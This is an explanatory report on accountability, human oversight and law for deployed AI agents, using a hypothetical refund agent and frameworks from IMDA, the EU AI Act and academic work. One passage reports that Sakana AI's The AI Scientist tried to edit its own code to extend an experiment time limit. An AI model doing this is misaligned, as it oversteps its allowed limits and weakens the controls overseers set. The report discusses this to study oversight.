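# Risk management for deployed AI agents: accountability, human oversight and learning from case studies

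## AI agents at work and the questions of responsibility they raise

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take several steps towards a goal, with tools that can change other systems. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to its input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model, but in their basic form they only answer questions, while an agent can also update a customer database, send an email, pay an invoice or deploy new code.

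Businesses use agents in customer service, software development and office administration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but it warns that such figures are prone to hype. An organisation that uses an agent in its work is the agent's deployer, whether or not it built the agent. Deployers have to decide who is responsible for what the agent does, and which of its actions a person must approve or monitor. Because the practice is new, regulators and companies also share written case studies of how particular deployments went.

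Responsibility is harder to settle for agents than for chatbots because the two do harm differently. A chatbot usually does harm through a person, such as someone who copies malicious code out of the chat window and runs it. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do the damage directly. A deployer who removes the person loses the last check on a bad output and the obvious person to question afterwards. People have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent goes wrong, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which is backed by more than 30 countries and cited by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

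### What an agent consists of

Companies and researchers disagree on exactly what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition describes what the user no longer has to do, while Anthropic's describes who controls the method. Users can also be confused about agents. The paper points to a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

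Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, offer a workable test. A system is an agent if it runs in a loop: it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. The loop is what allows a second attempt by another route when the first one fails. ("Plans" means only that the software produces what a reader would call a plan if a person had written it.)

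The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent. In an agent that handles refund requests for a retailer, for example, the model reads the customer's complaint and works out the next step. Instructions in ordinary language give the agent its role and its limits, such as a 30-day window for returns. Memory holds earlier messages and reference material. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that one can look up the order and another can send the money. Controls limit what these parts can do, and logs record each action so that somebody can reconstruct it later.

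A payment tool that rejects refunds above £100 is a more reliable limit than an instruction telling the agent not to make them, because the model may not follow the instruction. IMDA therefore advises deployers to prefer limits that don't depend on the model's compliance. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, losing track of long tasks, sensitivity to small changes in wording and misstated confidence among the ways models are unreliable.

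### Action-space, autonomy and the person's part

How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software-engineering agent set up in four ways.

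| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees the list of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot change files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with a person's approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and puts features and fixes into service on its own |

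An agent that can read everything but change nothing can work freely, since the worst it is likely to do is read something confidential or produce a wrong diagnosis. An agent that can change files with approval at each step could do far more damage, and the approvals prevent it only if someone reads each request. Limits on an agent's tools hold even when nobody is watching, which is a good argument for starting with least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and deciding about approvals afterwards.

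Autonomy is also separate from how clever the model is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, and show this by taking one agent with one model, one set of tools and one research task through five levels of autonomy. They name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. IMDA draws on their scale for its own four degrees of human involvement, which the refund agent can again illustrate:

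- Agent proposes, human operates: an employee reviews and approves every action the agent wants to take.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent asks before significant steps, such as any payment, and the employee can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent asks only at critical steps or when something fails, for example when a refund exceeds a set amount.
- Agent operates, human observes: the agent asks for nothing, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

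An approval checkpoint is a point in the work where the agent may not continue without a person's consent. Making the agent wait for consent puts a human in the loop. A human is on the loop if the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. The last of the four degrees counts as human on the loop only if somebody watches while the agent works, so an audit the following week is not enough.

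IMDA's version leaves out the consultant, the role in which the user gives the agent direction. In Feng and colleagues' research example, the agent asks a consultant what the final report should achieve, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. Confirming takes less thought than answering, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level.

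Scales like these are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, and notes the later levels for self-driving cars. The scales are not interchangeable. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper from four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), has five levels, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. "Operator" means the software in that scale, but the person in the scale of Feng and colleagues.

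A product's level of autonomy can also change. Staufer and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. On many business platforms, people configure the agent by hand, at a low level of autonomy, and the finished agent then runs at a much higher level when a new email or database change triggers it. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. A manager who agreed to an agent whose actions needed approval may not realise that it now runs without that check.

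### One mistaken refund

*When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026), an article by Treescape Technologies about its own line of business, describes a simple hypothetical failure. Within seconds, an agent reads a complaint, interprets the returns policy, refunds the customer and closes the case. The finance department later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never returned the item.

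Several parties contributed to that payment. IMDA describes a chain from the model's developer, through the providers of the platform, the tools and the finished application, to the deployer and the end users. One organisation can fill several of these roles. The model may have misread the policy, which points to its developer. The payment tool may have accepted the request without checking for a record of the return, which points to whoever supplied or connected it. The application may have come with approvals switched off, or the retailer may have instructed the agent to resolve complaints quickly without mentioning fraud. The customer may also have described the purchase falsely. Treescape names three candidates inside the retailer: whoever set the agent up, the staff who linked it to the payment system and the manager who approved its use.

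These explanations can all be true at once, so finding a cause does not settle who should be held responsible. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither fully controls or can see into the other's contribution. They argue that no single entity bears clear responsibility, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. They rely on public documentation, which is good evidence of how control is divided but much weaker evidence of how firms assign responsibility in private contracts. People also disagree about who is to blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports studies in which the answers included the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board and others.

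Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean three things. Task responsibility is having a job to do, such as testing the payment tool. Accountability is the duty to explain what was done and justify it to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

IMDA reproduces PwC Singapore's division of responsibilities for a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. One group advises on risk and controls, another builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft. The owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring proper human oversight. This arrangement is tidy partly because the specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a refund agent has already paid out the money by the time anyone checks its work.

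Liability is a separate question. If the agent overpays a customer, the retailer bears the loss first, though it may be able to recover the money from a supplier under their contract. If the agent refuses a refund the customer is entitled to, consumer law applies. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. Neither the contract nor the law determines which of the retailer's staff should explain the failure to the board.

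### Risk and automation bias

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that something goes wrong) and impact (how bad it is if it does). The simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, wrongly pays one in 200, and loses an average of £60 per mistake. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/200 × £60, or £300 a day. Halving either the error rate or the average loss would bring it down to £150. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called residual risk, and the deployer has to accept or refuse it.

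IMDA counts an agent's autonomy among the factors that raise likelihood, because more autonomous agents are less predictable, and the scope of its actions among those that raise impact. Access to outside systems raises both, since it exposes the agent to attack and lets its mistakes affect more systems. Reversibility also matters, but multiplying likelihood by impact captures it poorly. A tiny chance of exposing every customer's bank details might come to the same £300 a day, but the retailer could not undo the exposure by correcting an account.

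The natural safeguard is a person who approves each refund, but human supervision has a well-known weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. IMDA notes that this bias grows when a system has performed reliably in the past. At an error rate of one in 200, the employee approving refunds sees on average 199 sound proposals for every bad one, and each sound proposal reinforces trust in the agent. Improving the agent can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the remaining errors, so a deployer who counts both the lower error rate and the human check as full safeguards is probably overestimating their combined protection.

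### Three kinds of case study

People write three kinds of document about deployments like this one, and readers easily confuse them because all three tell the story of an organisation and its agent.

An incident report is written to establish what went wrong and why. For the refund, investigators would use the logs to reconstruct, in order, what the customer wrote, which version of the policy the model read and what the payment tool checked. Incident reports cover only failures, so they don't show how many similar agents ran without trouble.

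A good-practice case is an organisation's account of a deployment it considers well managed. Examples include the boxes that companies such as PwC, the bank OCBC and the software firm Dayos contributed to IMDA's framework. These contain details that outsiders could not otherwise get, such as which actions need a signature. But each company chose which deployment to describe and had an incentive to choose a flattering one.

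A teaching case describes a decision for readers to discuss, without giving the answer. Its writer may use real events, but selects them to make the choice difficult. A teaching case about the refund might end a week before launch. Customer service wants approvals switched off for anything under £100, finance objects, and the manager who has to sign knows only that the agent did well in the trial.

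## Theories of accountability and human oversight

If the manager approves the refund agent and it later pays out money it should not have, somebody will ask who must explain the mistake and whether the person supervising the agent could have prevented it. Scholars studied both questions long before language models existed, mostly in other cases, such as European Union agencies, oil spills and autonomous weapons. Their theories need some adapting to fit an agent that handles refunds.

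### Who can give an account

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court or an auditor. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, including informal ones such as bad publicity. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is merely supplying information. Openness alone isn't enough for accountability either. For example, a retailer that publishes its agent's logs isn't accountable until a particular person or body can question it about them.

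The agent itself seems poorly suited to the role of actor. It can produce text that reads like an explanation of the refund, but Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that such explanations are often incomplete, or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Even with a perfect explanation, the agent would have nothing at stake, whereas Bovens notes that people who expect a forum to judge them adjust their conduct in advance. Retraining may well improve an agent that pays out wrongly, but the retailer's staff or suppliers decide what counted as a mistake and what to change, so they are the people a forum could usefully question.

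Calling an agent "autonomous" can obscure people's part in what it does. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a rational being that can give itself moral law. Confusing the two meanings makes "the agent did it" sound like a complete explanation. Medsker and Virmani argue that one person always set the agent's permissions and another authorised its use.

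An employee who gave the agent its task or approved the payment fits the role of actor better, because they can give reasons and can lose a bonus or a job. But employees can account only for their own conduct, so if the agent worked unattended, the employee on duty has little to explain.

The deployer best fits the role of actor, which Bovens allows an organisation to fill. The retailer chose the agent, set its permissions and can pay a fine. Courts and regulators often deal with the organisation as a whole because that spares them from working out which employee did what, but someone inside the retailer still has to do so. Bovens describes a hierarchical approach, in which the most senior person answers to outsiders and then questions the staff below, and an individual approach, which judges people by their actual contributions. He considers the individual approach fairer for punishment,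 though it requires the most investigation.

The retailer will probably face several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Its finance director will ask why the money left the account. A consumer regulator is more likely to ask whether the agent refuses valid claims, so stricter rules that satisfy the finance director could cause trouble with the regulator.

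### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Identifying who is responsible is difficult because so many people contribute to what an organisation does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Everyone involved in the refund can try to deny responsibility on one of these grounds. The engineer who connected the payment tool might say that a colleague would have connected it anyway. The manager did not know that the tool never checks for a returned item, and the clerk had a daily target to meet.

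Thompson thinks organisations accept such excuses too easily. If "someone else would have done it" excuses the engineer, it also excuses the colleague, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance does not excuse a manager who should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if nobody could have foreseen this one. The clerk's target limits the clerk's options, but the clerk still has some responsibility for choosing among them.

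Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed anything its members did individually. *Designing Responsibility* proposes appointing people in advance to look for flaws in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends and interests in it. At the retailer, the overseer might be someone outside customer service who regularly reviews the agent's permissions.

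People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this would be wrong for machines that learn, because the manufacturer and operator cannot, in principle, predict their future behaviour. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that society faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

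A decent trial would show the retailer roughly how often the model misreads complaints, even though the retailer cannot predict which one it will misread next. Under Thompson's standard for ignorance, that much foresight is enough to hold the retailer accountable. If it knows the error rate and launches the agent anyway, it has made a choice that it can explain and others can criticise.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people can be answerable even for harms that nobody could have foreseen at the time. Someone whose role includes guarding against a type of harm had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against it, and so owes an explanation if it happens. They call this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it applies even to people who did nothing wrong. Blame is appropriate only if the person can neither justify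 what they did nor offer a good excuse. The model's provider may owe a full explanation too, so the total responsibility can be greater than what one party alone would bear.

This closes the gap for explanations but not entirely for blame. If the manager took every reasonable precaution and the agent still failed in a new way, perhaps nobody deserves blame, which is close to what Matthias claimed. The disagreement is about how often such cases arise, and they ought to be rare for refunds paid without a returned item.

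Organisations may also blame somebody too quickly. Passi and Singh take the term "moral crumple zone" from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish on human-robot interaction. It describes a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the power to prevent it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Passi and Singh fear that users of agents will become moral crumple zones, formally accountable for outcomes while losing sight of how the agent reached them. An approval checkpoint makes it easier to blame the user, because the log names the clerk who approved a payment even if that clerk had only a few seconds and a one-line summary to go on.

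An investigation of the refund would turn out differently under each of these accounts. If the problem is many hands, the investigators would find several people who each contributed and each have a partial excuse. If Matthias is right, they could establish exactly what happened and still find nobody they could fairly blame. If the retailer has a moral crumple zone, the investigation would be short and end by blaming the clerk. The problems can also reinforce each other, since a manager who finds it hard to divide the blame has a reason to blame the person nearest the payment.

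### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a general account of what a person needs to be genuinely in control of such a system. They began with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and governments wanted these weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may lack the information to judge what is happening or the means to change it. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapt from philosophical work on free will and knowledge.

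Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would have behaved differently if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it failed when shown a husky in the snow.

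The refund agent may have a similar fault. The retailer wants its goods back before it returns the money, but the agent might pay whenever a customer writes that the item is in the post. Most customers are honest, so the results would look right. A test for tracking would keep the customer's message the same in a case where the customer has posted nothing. The agent would still pay, which would show that it responds to the message rather than to the return.

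Connecting the payment tool to the warehouse's records would fix this without improving the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that if self-driving cars cannot cope safely with cyclists, planners can give the two separate lanes.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineer knows that the payment tool never checks for a return but regards refunds as customer service's business, while the manager accepts responsibility for refunds but believes that the tool makes the check. The condition fails because neither of them meets both requirements. A conversation between them before launch might have been enough to satisfy it.

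For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system that meets both conditions can be under meaningful control even if the responsible person is far away and does not approve every action. Such control does not guarantee good conduct. An agent instructed to stall every valid claim might track its deployer's reasons perfectly. The two conditions do not settle the moral question of whether the retailer's or the customer's reasons should count.

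### How supervision wears people down

A deployer may satisfy both conditions at launch and lose them later, because the people overseeing the agent change. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. A clerk who used to process returns by hand would have learned which customers' stories to doubt. That knowledge fades after a year of approving the agent's proposals, and a new clerk may never acquire it.

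Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents has the same effect, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to get a task done while judging whether each step is correct and safe. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, messages and records of tool use faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with the agent's recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, which is known as anchoring. And the more the agent does, the less its supervisors practise the skills they need to check it.

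They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train language models and evaluate agents. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer treats that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it to, and these summaries encourage even less scrutiny.

The paper argues for a position, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Research on attention and automation goes back decades. The evidence that AI use erodes people's thinking is newer, and some of it comes from activities unlike supervising agents, such as writing essays with a chatbot. For people who do supervise agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and early studies of programmers. The claim that supervisors' attention will lapse is therefore better supported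 than the claim that their expertise will decay, and the feedback loop is more speculative than either.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent needs a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people cannot learn to do it.

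Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reading an explanation takes attention, which is already in short supply, the explanation may be wrong, and no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The most ambitious objection is that developers will eventually align agents so reliably with what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a common method of alignment, training on people's preferences, depends on human judgement, which they expect to grow weaker.

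Both developers and deployers can improve human review. Developers can design software that has reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or that groups related actions so reviewers can judge them as a whole. Deployers can schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the underlying work without the agent, and assign reviews only to people who don't benefit from approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the agent's proposals. These can show whether a fall in the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, is due to a better agent or less attentive reviewers. Suppose that of 1,000 refunds proposed each day, five are wrong, and the clerk rejects four of those and nothing else, so the override rate is 0.4%. If the rate falls to 0.2% a few months later, the agent may be making only two mistakes a day, with the clerk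 catching both, or it may still be making five, with the clerk missing three. Only the inattentive clerk would miss many of the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of attention can stop being a good one once people work to improve their scores.

### What a supervisor needs

Samir Passi co-wrote both that paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so unsurprisingly the two agree on much. Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, are more specific about what the supervisor has to supervise. They describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what the user asks for and what the agent does. Errors can enter when the agent turns the goal into a plan and again when it carries out the plan.

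During tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research, some experiments ran over their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who looked only at the finished result could have missed this.

For oversight to work across this gap, Passi and Singh say, the user needs four things. At the retailer they might look like this:

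- Knowledge: the clerk understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, for example by taking customers at their word.
- Observation: the clerk can see and interpret what the agent did. The screen shows the purchase date and whether the warehouse has the item, as well as the agent's conclusion.
- Control: the clerk or a colleague can restrict the agent's tools and data, or require confirmation for payments above a certain amount.
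- Intervention: the clerk can stop or correct the agent in time, which for a refund usually means before the money leaves.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh find that companies building agents concentrate on intervention and, to some extent, control. One likely reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

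Showing the person overseeing an agent everything it does would not help much. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that would let them recognise a failure in time to act.

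This list is more demanding than tracing in one respect, because Passi and Singh ask whether the person who can stop the agent has what the job requires, whereas tracing requires only that somebody in the chain understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. They put much of the burden on deployers, who should give supervisors enough time and training and decide in advance who may halt the agent or withdraw its access. They also advise deployers to make access to the vendor's logs a condition of adopting the agent, since a vendor may be less cooperative after something has gone wrong.

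### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues doubt that watching an agent can ever be enough. There is little point in having an agent if a person reviews every action, but a person who reviews only the overall pattern may not see it until the harm is done. They propose adding "anticipatory oversight", in which the person in charge does much of the oversight work before the agent starts.

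That person writes a "normative agenda", which states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what values should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. After the agent has acted, the same person inspects what it did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. Approval checkpoints are still used, but the agenda determines when they apply.

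The main example is an agent that manages correspondence for the leader of a research group. It declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about supervising students and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. In the language of meaningful human control, the agent tracked the immediate reasons for each decision but not her longer-term commitments. Asking her to approve each refusal would probably not have helped, since she would have found each one reasonable.

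The agenda also helps determine who is responsible afterwards. If the group leader carelessly left students out of the agenda, or never inspected the results, she is at fault. If the agenda covered students and the agent did not follow it, the provider is accountable. This resembles Thompson's idea of assigning responsibility for an organisation's design before anything goes wrong.

Passi and Singh recommend a similar practice, which they call steering: configuring and guiding an agent before it runs. They warn that with too little guidance the agent may misread the goal, but spelling out every detail takes so much effort that delegating the task is no longer worthwhile. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda will be complete and rely on repeated revision to improve it. That seems reasonable for correspondence, where an early mistake might make a student miss one meeting. It seems less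 so for an agent that can delete a database, because its first mistake may do serious damage.

They also disagree about who should carry the burden. Passi and Singh divide it between builders and deployers. Baum and colleagues develop their account for a single human supervisor, and say it would need further work to cover several supervisors or an organisation. This is a serious limitation because organisations deploy business agents. A company could name one employee to be in charge, but strict answerability might then turn that employee into a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues distinguish owing an explanation from deserving blame, but managers may not make that distinction when they decide whom to discipline.

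Anticipatory oversight also has the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe, because inspecting an agent's record takes attention. Baum and colleagues accept that a person without support will fail at anticipatory oversight, and that written agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre". They would postpone the use of high-risk agents where the technology does not let people set, inspect and revise an agenda properly.

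### What theory cannot settle

All these accounts describe how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. A retailer can use the tracking test to find out whether its own agent responds to the wrong thing, but not how common the fault is elsewhere. Similarly, the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't establish whether employers usually blame the clerk or rarely do.

Theory also gives little help in choosing between remedies, some of which work against each other. Asking reviewers to write down their own decision first keeps them thinking, but it also adds to the workload that tires them. Moving staff between tasks prevents fatigue but may keep them from learning how a particular agent tends to behave. Mitchell and colleagues say that several remedies should work together, and mark some of them as new proposals. They also mention early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce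 overreliance, so a safeguard that works in a trial might not stay in use for long in a busy office. Testing this would require counting the errors reviewers catch with and without a given safeguard, and continuing to count after the novelty has worn off.

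## What laws and governance frameworks require of deployers

Laws and official guidance specify some things that theory leaves open, such as what a supervisor must be able to do and which excuses a company may not use in court. They are good evidence of what lawmakers and regulators want from deployers, but not of whether deployers comply or whether complying prevents harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside both lists, but the high-risk rules would normally apply if the retailer used an agent to shortlist job applicants.

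Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

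- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

This is close to Passi and Singh's account of what a supervisor needs, with automation bias added. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. It also doesn't define "safe state". Stopping an agent partway through changing 100 employees' salaries might leave 40 changed and 60 unchanged, and someone would have to decide whether finishing or reversing the changes was safer.

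Article 14 of the EU AI Act rarely requires a human in the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight only has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so a person who watches and can step in may be enough.

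The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. A company that assigned oversight of an agent to an untrained recruiter with no power to stop it would breach this rule, so the article offers some protection against moral crumple zones. But it doesn't define how much support is enough, so a well-qualified recruiter might still have to check 400 applications a day.

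Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately and before anyone else. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

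None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the annotated *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

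### Blaming the AI in court

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a narrower law that took effect on 1 January 2026, limits the defenses available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, usually bases responsibility on human action and allows defences when harm has an independent cause, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company might therefore argue that an agent that chose its own steps was an independent cause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), also warned that courts might struggle to decide whether anyone could have foreseen an AI's behaviour and who was to blame for it.

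AB 316 bars deployers from arguing that they aren't responsible because their agent acted alone, but it doesn't make them liable for everything the agent does. Someone who sues still has to prove their case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which is why the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". If the refund agent wrongly closes a customer's account and the customer sues, the retailer can still argue that the loss had another cause or that the vendor was mostly at fault.

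A retailer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument is difficult to judge because the law allows evidence about foreseeability but forbids blaming the agent's autonomy, and that autonomy may be what made its behaviour hard to foresee. Courts will have to decide how to separate the two arguments. A retailer that measured the agent's errors in a trial would presumably find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen them, at least for the kinds of error the trial revealed.

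A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse without relying on a special law. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

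The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt also had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another.

The ruling is about a small claim and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a customer, Moffatt, who reasonably relied on wrong information from a chatbot. A customer who tricks an agent into granting an absurd discount would raise a different question. The tribunal did not have to decide how an airline and its software supplier should share a loss, which is likely to matter more when an agent is built from several companies' products.

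### What the US consumer regulator has signalled

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. On 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compared agents to tools at a Reuters event in Austin. He argued that if a tool does what someone tells it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers this the clearest message so far from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

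*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson's statement that when AI companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it following its instructions. That may be true of those incidents, but Brinsa points out that an agent can also break its written rules while staying within the access people gave it. For example, a retailer might tell its agent never to refund an unreturned item but connect it to a payment tool that allows such refunds. The person who set the permissions then made the mistake possible, even though the person who wrote the instruction tried to prevent it. Comparing the agent to an obedient tool doesn't help decide which of them is responsible.

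Ferguson has also resisted holding suppliers liable for everything their customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it illegally. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. A supplier of agents could defend itself with the same reasoning, which might leave the deployer as the easier target.

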